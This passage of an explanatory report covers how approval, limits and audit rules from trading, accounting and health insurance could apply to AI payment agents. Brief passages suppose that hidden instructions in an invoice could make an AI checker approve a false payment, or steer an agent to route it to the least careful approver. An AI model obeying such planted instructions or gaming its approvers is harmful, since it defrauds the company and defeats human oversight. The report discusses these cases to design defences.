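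Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* gives the end of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. Paris reports that the revision of Annex 11 had drawn about 2,900 comments, which the drafters had sorted but not yet reviewed in detail as of April.

### Share trading: limits in place of approval

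A trading firm's software may send thousands of orders in a second, and an order that waits for a human is often worthless. Financial regulators have therefore never required a person to approve each order, and instead regulate the process around the orders.

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name with no check by the broker. Before an order reaches the market, automatic controls must block it if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with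 narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

RTS 6, the EU's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since 2018 and is more detailed. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. While the software trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event. Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, which the American rule does not specifically require. Every year the risk function writes a validation report for senior management to approve.

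RTS 6 requires human decisions at two points, both of which arise rarely enough for people to decide carefully. A person designated by senior management must authorise any new algorithm or substantial update before the firm uses it. If the firm wants to send an order that its software controls have blocked, the risk function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. This second requirement is close to a two-person rule, but it applies only to the few orders that are blocked.

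### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code to let its order router take part. In an October 2013 order, the SEC reconstructed what went wrong.

The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

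In the last days of July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

When trading opened, the eighth server treated the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg. It received 212 customer orders and, with no working counter to stop it, sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Outside investors rescued the company within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

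People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and could not stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for this kind of emergency. Its engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which let Power Peg run on those too.

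The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. At the day's average pace, the router would have reached that limit in about a second. But someone was simply supposed to know the limit, and nothing connected it to the flow of orders.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The agency found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left the firm, had not tied its accounts to capital limits that would block orders automatically, and had no adequate procedures for installing new code or responding to incidents. It also found the chief executive's 2012 certification defective because the certification did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

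Either kind of safeguard would probably have helped. A second technician could have compared eight servers in minutes, and two-person rules work well for rare, consequential acts like this one. An automatic limit would have worked even if both technicians had overlooked the server. But Knight is one extreme case, and it is better evidence of the harm from having no working limit than of how well limits perform in the firms that have them.

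### Validating the machine or capping the damage

| | Drug manufacturing | Share trading |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The equipment does its job reliably | Orders cannot exceed preset limits |
| What people do during operation | Check that the equipment worked | Watch, halt trading and rule on blocked orders |
| What happens if the software is wrong | The checker should notice before the drug is sold | The firm loses money, up to the limit |
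| Who answers for it | The checker named in the batch record | The chief executive or senior management |

The rules for the two industries differ because errors cause different kinds of harm. A drug company cannot accept any number of poisoned patients, so it has to prevent errors. A trading firm can survive a loss of known size and can add up the money as orders go out, so a cap can work. A cap doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, as when an agent deletes a live environment. Data theft falls in between, because a company can limit how many customer records an agent reads in an hour, but the first hundred may be the ones that matter.

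Validation also suits only work that someone can define in advance. A cleaning machine has a fixed cycle, so a company can list its branching steps and check each one. An AI agent chooses what to do next after every action, so under the 1982 policy nearly every action would be a branching step, and the payments agent described earlier would again need close to 4,000 checks a day. The company could avoid this by confining the agent to a fixed sequence, in which it reads an invoice, fills in a form and stops, but that would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

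### Could an AI agent or an AI checker qualify?

An agent that prepares payments for one human to check resembles the arrangement the FDA accepts, with the agent in place of the equipment. It would cut the checking time for the 80 daily payments and changes of bank details from two hours to one. But the FDA accepts its arrangement on the assumption that the equipment is dependable and the human check is a backstop. If the agent is easier to fool than a clerk, replacing a clerk with it weakens the control.

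Inconsistent answers are an obstacle to using an AI model as a checker, but probably not the decisive one. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that drug companies already validate biological tests whose results vary, and employ people who reach different conclusions on different days. The companies measure the variation and set limits for it. The Claude Code classifier's answers varied when Yang and colleagues gave it the same actions again, but its high miss rate was as much of a problem.

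A seeded test could establish that rate. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a checker misses fewer than 1% of faults. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all of n planted faults would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The checker would therefore need to catch 299 planted faults in a row. To show that it misses fewer than 10%, the rate assumed earlier for a good human reviewer, it would need to catch only 29. A fairly small test could therefore show that a checker matches a company's human reviewers, if the company knows how well they do, which Drapeau says most organisations have never measured.

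The result applies only to the model tested and the kinds of fault in the test, so updates are the harder problem. The draft Annex 22 requires a company to evaluate any change to a model and to justify a decision not to retest, but Drapeau notes that a vendor may change a hosted model, its instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. A company that cannot see the change does not know that its test result no longer applies. It could insist on a fixed version with notice of any replacement, and repeat the 299-fault test before switching. Drapeau would likewise qualify the human reviewer for only one task on one version of one system. One of his tests is whether the reviewer can spot a materially altered fact under realistic time pressure.

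With weighing machines, neither the FDA nor Annex 22 had to address hidden instructions, because an ingredient contains no text that could mislead a scale. A checker that catches 299 ordinary faults may still approve a payment because of an instruction hidden in the invoice. The planted faults would therefore have to include attacks, and new ones each time.

Limits like those used in share trading are much less affected by changes to the model, because they do not depend on how it behaves. A payment system that rejects anything over $25,000 will do so whichever version of the model made the request. The agent must not be able to change the limit, just as the market access rule requires brokers to keep control of their own checks. For the same reason, a numerical limit is safer here than a second AI model that a vendor can alter.

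The rest of the trading rules would need adjusting. A yearly review is too infrequent for a model that changes every few months. Under a rule like RTS 6, someone would also have to authorise each substantial update before use, which is impossible if the vendor installs it unannounced.

The most a company can lose to a corrupted agent is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody stops it. Suppose the payments agent normally pays out $350,000 a day, the company caps it at $500,000, and staff compare payments with bank statements every three days. An attacker could take up to $1.5 million. If payments to accounts added in the past month had a separate cap of $20,000 a day, an attacker who needed a new account could take at most $60,000. The lower cap would also block larger payments to genuine suppliers with new accounts, and two people could then decide whether to let those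 through.

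## Financial-control audits: what counts as evidence that a check works

A US public company that has set its limits and chosen its checkers may still have to convince its external auditor that they work. The auditor may have to give an opinion on the company's financial controls as well as its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors, and its *AS 2201* sets out how they test a control. The standard dates from 2007, but it covers both human approvals and automated checks, so much of it applies to an AI agent's payments.

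The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws, or combinations of flaws, that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors) in the accounts. A company with even one material weakness does not have effective controls. The audit covers less than most two-person rules do, because theft is relevant only if the loss could materially affect the accounts. The auditor of a large company may therefore have no reason to test a rule on small payments.

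### Design and operation

Auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect material errors and fraud when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. The operation is effective if such people carry it out that way in practice.

Citibank's approval control for its payment to Revlon's lenders probably failed in both operation and design. All three approvers misunderstood the same screen, and a control does not operate effectively if the people performing it lack the necessary competence. The design was weak because no step compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due that day.

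For the payments agent described earlier, the control's design is flawed if the two approvers see only the agent's summary. The company can't fix that by making sure both people approve every payment. If an approver shares their password with a colleague, the design may be sound, but the control has failed in operation.

Under AS 2201, auditors also need not test redundant controls "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". Redundancy is an objective of a two-person rule, so an auditor who relies on the rule should test both approvals. If a company has two approvals without such a rule, the auditor could test only one.

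### From asking to re-performing

The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. For the approval of a payment, they might look like this:

| Test, from least to most evidence | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the approver how they check a payment |
| Observation | Watches the approver check some |
| Inspection | Reads the approval record and the documents behind it |
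| Re-performance | Checks the payment again from the invoice and the supplier record |

Auditors can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control works. Observation can also mislead them, because an approver who knows an auditor is watching will probably open every invoice.

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the risk, which is affected by factors such as how often the control operates, how much judgement it takes, and whether key staff or the volume or nature of the transactions have changed. A company that has an AI agent handle its payments may change several of these at once, so last year's test of the same approval step is weak evidence that the step works this year.

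AS 2201 requires the auditor to test a control directly. The auditor can't conclude that a control works just because other audit tests found no misstatements, so a company can't show that its approvals work by pointing out that nobody has found a wrong payment. The standard does accept that an effective control may sometimes fail.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

In October 2013, the PCAOB's staff issued Practice Alert No. 11 about problems its inspectors often found in audits of controls. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a membership body for audit firms, summarised the alert two months later. According to CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), verifying that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

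This part of the alert covers management reviews, in which a manager compares figures with expected values and investigates the differences. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did to identify, investigate and resolve those differences, what information they used, and whether they had the competence and authority to do so. The precision of the review also matters. If a manager reviews the agent's total payments each day and investigates only when they differ from the expected $350,000 by more than $50,000, a theft of $20,000 will not prompt an investigation, even if the manager is conscientious.

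The same reasoning applies to approving single payments. A log entry with a name and a time shows only that someone signed. Better evidence would include the documents the approver opened, the account number they found in the supplier record, and any question they raised and how they settled it. Refusals and queries are especially useful because a person who approves everything unread leaves none. Written reasons are less reliable because Moosmann and colleagues found security analysts who gave poor explanations for correct decisions.

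CAQ also covers reports that a computer system produces. If a reviewer relies on one, the auditor has to test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness as well as the review. An agent's payment summary is such a report, so if approvers work from it, the auditor has to test the controls over the agent's output too. If they work from invoices and supplier records that the agent can't edit, the auditor has less to test.

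Audit firms also use a second-person check, and it has similar problems. A separate senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, evaluates the team's main judgements before the firm issues its report. In December 2013 the PCAOB reported that, in a number of audits, its inspectors had found deficiencies this reviewer should have caught. The reviewer's notes must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the work understand what the reviewer did. Companies could hold their payment approvers to the same standard, at least for large payments.

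### What a sample of approvals can show

AS 2201 does not fix a sample size for these tests. Suppose the agent releases 80 payments a day on 250 days a year, or 20,000 in all, and the auditor picks 25 at random. All 25 have the two approvals that company policy requires. If a share p of all payments lacked an approval, the chance of drawing 25 good ones would be (1 − p)²⁵. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. For a sample of n with no failures, the highest failure rate that remains possible is therefore

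1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A single failure raises the limit considerably.

| Payments sampled | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed | Highest plausible failure rate if one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If an auditor tests 25 payments and finds that all had a second approval, as many as 2,260 of the year's 20,000 payments could still lack one. With 60 payments tested and the same result, the maximum falls to about 970.

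Software can remove this uncertainty. If the payment system records every approval, the auditor can search all 20,000 records, rather than a sample, for payments without two different human accounts. The auditor would still have to test whether the records are complete and whether people share logins.

But both the sample and the full search measure only whether approval happened, not whether the approvers catch faults. In the Australian children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, nurses double-checked more than nine in ten of the doses that required it, but almost never independently.

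Re-performance is stronger evidence that a check works, but faults are usually too rare for it to be conclusive. If one payment in 1,000 reaches the approvers with a fault, a random sample of 60 contains no faulty payment 94% of the time. An auditor who carefully re-performed all 60 checks would then agree with the approvers on every payment, even if the approvers had clicked "yes" without reading anything. The company would need nearly three years to accumulate 59 naturally occurring faults, and would have to find out about all of them.

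### Fifty-nine planted faults

A seeded test avoids the wait by planting faults. A reviewer must catch 59 out of 59 planted faults to show, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 95%, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 for a miss rate below 1%. At about eight planted faults a week, the rate suggested earlier for the payments agent, the test would take a little over seven weeks.

Even excellent reviewers often fail this test. Someone who catches 99% of faults has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the company planted 93 faults and allowed one miss, that reviewer's chance of passing would rise to 76% without weakening the standard of proof. But the company has to choose the rule in advance. A reviewer with a true catch rate of exactly 95% passes the 59-fault test about one time in 20, so in ten attempts they would have a 39% chance of passing at least once.

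Most human checkers would fail a test that requires 59 catches in a row to show a 95% catch rate. The experienced pairs of nurses in Westbrook's trial caught 82.5% of planted errors, and at that rate the chance of catching 59 in a row is about one in 85,000. A 95% target may be too high for people doing this work. Catching 14 planted faults out of 14 is enough to show a rate of at least 80%. A company that can tolerate one miss in five could openly adopt an 80% target, and it would then know how many errors its other safeguards need to stop.

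An auditor might give some weight to a seeded test, in which faults are planted for the control to catch, because it resembles re-performance. Re-performance is one of the four kinds of test in AS 2201, though planting faults is not, and in both someone runs the control on an item whose right answer is known. Under the standard, auditors may also use work by a company's own staff, depending on how competent and objective they are, but should do more themselves as the risk rises. A seeded test designed by internal auditors should therefore count for more than one the payments team ran on itself. This is an inference from the standard, and individual auditors may see it differently.

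### Alternative and compensating controls

Under AS 2201, a small company with too few employees to separate duties or spare a second approver may use alternative controls instead. The auditor evaluates whether those controls meet the same objective. If they do, the design is not deficient just because it differs from a large company's.

An auditor considers compensating controls after finding a deficiency, when deciding how serious it is. The control must be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Suppose only one person approves the agent's payments, but the company has the daily cap and the three-day comparison with bank statements described earlier, which together limit a theft to $1.5 million. Together they may be precise enough if an error becomes material at $5 million, but not if the threshold is $1 million. Even with the higher threshold, the auditor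 has to test whether staff would recognise a false payment on the statement, because otherwise the theft could continue indefinitely.

An auditor's acceptance of a compensating control applies only to the audit, so the company must still comply with a separate rule that requires two people, such as Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act.

### Automated controls and the unchanged program

Under paragraph .47 of AS 2201, auditors would generally expect an automated control to carry a lower risk than one that depends on a person, if the relevant general IT controls are effective. General IT controls govern who can change or access programs and how the computers run. A payment system that releases money only after two different accounts have approved will apply that condition to every payment, however many there are in a day, provided nobody can alter the program or create an extra account without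 being noticed.

The same paragraph lists a control's complexity and the judgement it involves among the factors that affect its risk. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine takes far more judgement than counting approvals, so the paragraph does not express a general preference for AI checkers.

The standard also allows benchmarking for fully automated controls. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, after verifying that it has not changed and that the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, which the auditor must keep testing, are still effective. A reliable record of when the company's programs were compiled can serve as evidence that nobody has altered them. The auditor has to renew the baseline after a period that depends on the circumstances.

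Benchmarking is poorly suited to an AI model that a vendor hosts and updates. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers access or modify the source code. Customers can't access or modify a hosted model's code either, but the vendor can replace the model at any time. Anthropic changed the default model behind Claude Code's classifier in July 2026, so a June baseline would have given an auditor little evidence about the checker in use in August.

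A company could ask for a fixed version of the model and freeze its instructions and filters too. That would meet the requirement for an unchanged program, but two difficulties remain. The first is that a control also depends on its data. In the standard's example, an interest calculation relies on a table of rates, which an auditor can inspect. An AI checker's answer depends on everything it reads, including an invoice that a stranger wrote, so new wording could defeat it even if the model hasn't changed.

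The other difficulty is that a checker may give different answers to the same input, as Yang and colleagues found with Claude Code's classifier. The baseline for such a checker would have to be a measured catch rate with a margin of error, not a simple pass. The auditor would also need a threshold below which the control counted as ineffective, and AS 2201 does not set one.

Benchmarking might therefore suit a frozen model that reads a narrow range of documents, if the auditor renews the baseline often. For any other model, the company has to repeat the seeded test after each update. With monthly updates and 59 faults per test, the company would need 708 test items a year. A model can work through them quickly, but someone has to write them and keep them realistic.

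If the vendor's service is part of the company's financial systems, the auditor may be able to use a report by the vendor's own auditor. The report must include tests of whether the vendor's controls operated effectively, because a description of the controls is not evidence that they did. The auditor must also consider what has changed since the period the report covers. A report on how securely the vendor stores data would do little to help the auditor judge whether the vendor's model recognises a forged invoice.

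All this favours splitting the checks between ordinary software and an AI checker. The company can use ordinary software, which an auditor can benchmark, to enforce the two-approval requirement, the payment cap and the waiting period for new accounts. It can then add an AI checker and measure its performance as it would a new employee's.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Companies need a framework to assess their controls against, and AS 2201 mentions COSO's as an example. COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission) is a private initiative of five accounting and auditing bodies. It released guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Three academics and two practitioners, one from the accounting firm EY and one from the technology company Meta, wrote the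 guidance. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) advises companies to treat a model's outputs "as claims requiring validation".

The guidance sorts uses of AI into eight capability types, one of which covers agents that carry out multi-step tasks with minimal human input. Its example is an agent that pulls figures from the ledger, reconciles them, assigns follow-up work, escalates exceptions and compiles a package for a person to review. The person reviews the finished package but does not approve each step.

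Emett and his co-authors want human review in proportion to the risk, ranging from redoing all the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions. If software matches accounting entries to documents, and a manager approves the result after looking only at the software's output, they consider management to be relying on the AI. The company then has to record the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sampling, and keep enough evidence to support the control. Management is not relying on the AI if an employee redoes the matching for all or some of the entries and documents the review.

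By this definition, many approvals of agent actions count as reliance on the agent. If the approver reads only what the agent wrote, an auditor should ask for evidence about the agent too, even if the company describes the approver as an independent check. For uses with a significant impact, the guidance suggests logs that include prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions, settings and plug-ins. Those logs would help an investigator reconstruct how a bad payment happened.

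The guidance calls for two people mostly when the system itself is changed. Several people must approve a change to the threshold above which an agent may post entries automatically, and dual control applies to updates to the rules that detect anomalies. Whoever configures the AI should not also review its output. Involving a second person in system changes makes sense because they are rare and each one affects thousands of later actions.

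Agents that route work can also send it to the wrong person. In one of the guidance's examples, a system assigned the papers from a control test to a junior employee because its record of staff expertise had a wrong label. The company then required a secondary check before the system routed high-risk papers. A payments agent that can choose its approver could do more harm. It might learn to favor the manager who answers fastest, or an attacker's hidden instructions might make it send a false payment for approval to the manager who asks the fewest questions. The payment system should assign approvers by a rule that the agent can't change.

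The guidance also supports using AI to check AI. One of the five leading approaches it lists is "multi-model validation", in which a company compares the outputs of independent models or compares a model with a conventional algorithm. The others include human review and testing on prepared cases. Emett and his co-authors add that AI monitoring systems must themselves be monitored. They do not present a second model as a substitute for the second person in a two-person rule.

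The guidance asks companies to reassess the risk before a significant change takes effect, including changes by a vendor, but one of its illustrations shows how hard that can be. A vendor updated the text-recognition software that a legal team used to read contracts, and accuracy fell. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. If a payments agent's checker were also monitored quarterly, it could be weakened for up to three months before anyone noticed.

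Emett and his co-authors suggest that the definition of a control failure may have to change, because AI systems do not always give the same answer to the same input. Companies would set tolerances for accuracy, data leakage and other qualities instead of using a single pass-or-fail standard. This could work for auditors if the tolerances come with test results. Without those results, a company could describe faults as within tolerance without having counted them.

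COSO's guidance is voluntary. EisnerAmper, an accounting firm, predicts that external auditors will increasingly refer to it when they evaluate controls over AI. The prediction is plausible, but it is a firm's advice to potential clients and does not bind any auditor.

### What FINRA and the Financial Stability Board have said about agents

Financial supervisors have started to address agents directly, mostly through recommendations. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warned in a December 2025 report that agents may act "without human validation and approval", exceed the authority that the user meant to give them, and take steps that are hard to trace. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the monitoring practices in FINRA's report, which include logging prompts and outputs, recording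 which model version was in use and when, and having people check regularly for errors.

FINRA returned to the subject on 27 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes. An experienced clerk may hesitate when a familiar supplier's invoice arrives from a strange address, even without a written rule. If a company replaces the clerk with an agent, it has to put that knowledge into a rule or make sure an approver has it.

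FINRA's latest oversight report, for 2027, came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*) lists the report's suggested safeguards for agents: narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

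The suggestion to keep agents out of payment systems largely avoids the question of who approves their payments. An agent could still draft a payment, but a person would have to enter it, and the firm's existing rule for human makers and checkers would apply. This is the most cautious option, but it gives up much of the time an agent could save. The person entering the payment may also copy the agent's draft without reading it, which effectively makes the agent the maker. Elsewhere, the same FINRA report still favours human approval of individual items. For private credit funds, it highlights the practice of having a principal, a senior supervisor at the firm, approve every customer's subscription in advance.

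The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, is more permissive. In June, FSB (2026) proposed a "menu" of 12 practices that financial institutions could apply to AI. The FSB's July slide presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explains that the practices are not meant to set an international standard or prescribe one approach. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the proposal as a move away from continuous human monitoring, because people can review only so much at scale.

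The final version, published on 15 October, puts more emphasis on human oversight. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, with more intensive oversight for riskier uses. This approach resembles the risk tiers that some Claude Code users set up for themselves and does not require approval of every action.

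The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is relevant to two-person rules, although Reuters does not make the connection, because a bank that classed its agents as employees might have been tempted to count one as the second approver.

Auditors of US public companies must follow AS 2201, and the 2013 staff alert explains requirements that already bound them. The safeguards and practices from FINRA, the FSB and COSO are recommendations. None of the statements described here allows an AI checker to count as the second person. They don't cover every supervisor, so a bank in Singapore or the euro area, or a company that handles card data, would have to ask its own supervisor or assessor before replacing an approver with a model. Supervisors could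 in principle accept this, since the EU's guidelines for drug factories already allow "validated electronic means" in place of a second operator when staff enter critical data by hand.

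## Approving in batches: Cigna's claim denials and a design for a payments agent

Two people who have to approve 80 payments a day can save time with batch approval, in which one decision covers several actions. The American health insurer Cigna used batch approval on a very large scale. Software selected the claims to reject, and doctors signed the rejections. Patients have sued over whether those signatures counted as decisions by a doctor.

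### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna's doctors did this. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared the test or treatment on each bill with a list of the diagnoses that justified it. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

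Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, about 40 hours' work at the average pace. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Rejecting a claim after individual review could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would reject 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, probably less than an individual review would have cost. Batching therefore added denials where there had been no review, and Cigna could afford them only because its doctors spent almost no time on them.

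Cigna replies that PxDx exists to pay doctors faster. By its account, the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94% of the claims go through automatically. Cigna says the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and the patient's doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected diagnosis code. It adds that savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. It also says PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. Matching codes by a fixed rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although nothing in ProPublica's report suggests that Cigna used machine learning.

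If the 94% figure held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6% of about five million claims. Letting software approve the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a person is sensible, and many schemes for AI agents do the same. If the former doctors' accounts are accurate, Cigna's arrangement failed at the human review step, because the doubtful cases got almost no human attention.

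### What the batch hid from the doctor signing it

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which found a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. The reason for the test was in his patient file, but the former employees said that doctors signing PxDx batches did not open patient files.

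Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), which sets out both sides' positions in the lawsuit. The company says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Two former doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender.

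Even by Cigna's account, the doctors saw little beyond what the software had already compared. A reviewer who applies the same policy to the same codes will nearly always reach the same answer as the software, just as Citibank's three approvers agreed when they relied on the same screen.

The batch also hid differences between the claims, which looked alike on the screen because the software had flagged them all for the same reason. Presumably some patients had tests they did not need, and others had a doctor who entered the wrong code. Others may have had the test for a good reason that Cigna's list left out.

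Cigna was unlikely to learn of its mistakes from appeals, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to one of its internal documents. In May 2023, ProPublica reported on a letter from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee investigating PxDx. She noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve care in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't show that PxDx denials were right. But the 80% figure can't be used to estimate how many were wrong, because refusing to approve care in advance is a different kind of decision and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

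A payments team has a stronger incentive to be careful than Cigna's reviewers, because its wrong approvals cost its own company money, while Cigna's errors cost patients and their doctors money. But both kinds of approver face a long queue in which the software is usually right.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna and California's SB 1120

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna presented evidence that it had rejected their claims in another way. Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's summary, he found that the plaintiffs could not point to any plan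 term that required coverage or prohibited using software to identify claims for denial.

Drozd did let the other three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of their health plans. Two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. The plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process satisfied this. Drozd rejected a reading that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and called it an abuse of discretion (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

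At that stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors looked or what they read. It does suggest that a company may use software to select cases, but that clicking to accept the software's result may not count as a person's decision where the company has promised one. In its formal answer a month later, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna regards the doctors' sign-off as part of that process, so the dispute is about what the sign-off involved.

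In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed schedule, the two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, would ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and the last brief on that question would be due on 15 March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing over PxDx in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

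California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lets health insurers use AI and other software to review claims. But only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's own circumstances. The law amended section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code. The plaintiffs rely on an older part of that section, which already required a licensed professional to make such decisions. Their claims were denied before SB 1120 took effect, so their case does not directly test the new wording.

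SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who opens every file for two seconds might appear compliant in the records. A regulator would need to know what the doctor considered as well as who signed. Other states are also proposing laws, which the law firm Reed Smith warns may restrict algorithms that insurers have used for years.

### How current guidance sorts an agent's actions

Guidance on AI agents recommends asking people to review fewer actions, to prevent rubber-stamping. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them. They recommend human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The Singapore Consensus lists batch review as one option but gives no batch size or other conditions.

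Bengio and colleagues also summarise Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It has four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and user-set boundaries.

AWS offers more detailed advice to its customers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk ones run while staff receive a notification, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. A separate page on security, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, draws the lines differently. Applied to the payments agent described earlier, the three schemes would probably give these results:

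| Action | AWS's reliability page | AWS's security page | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | Runs alone | Runs alone | Runs alone |
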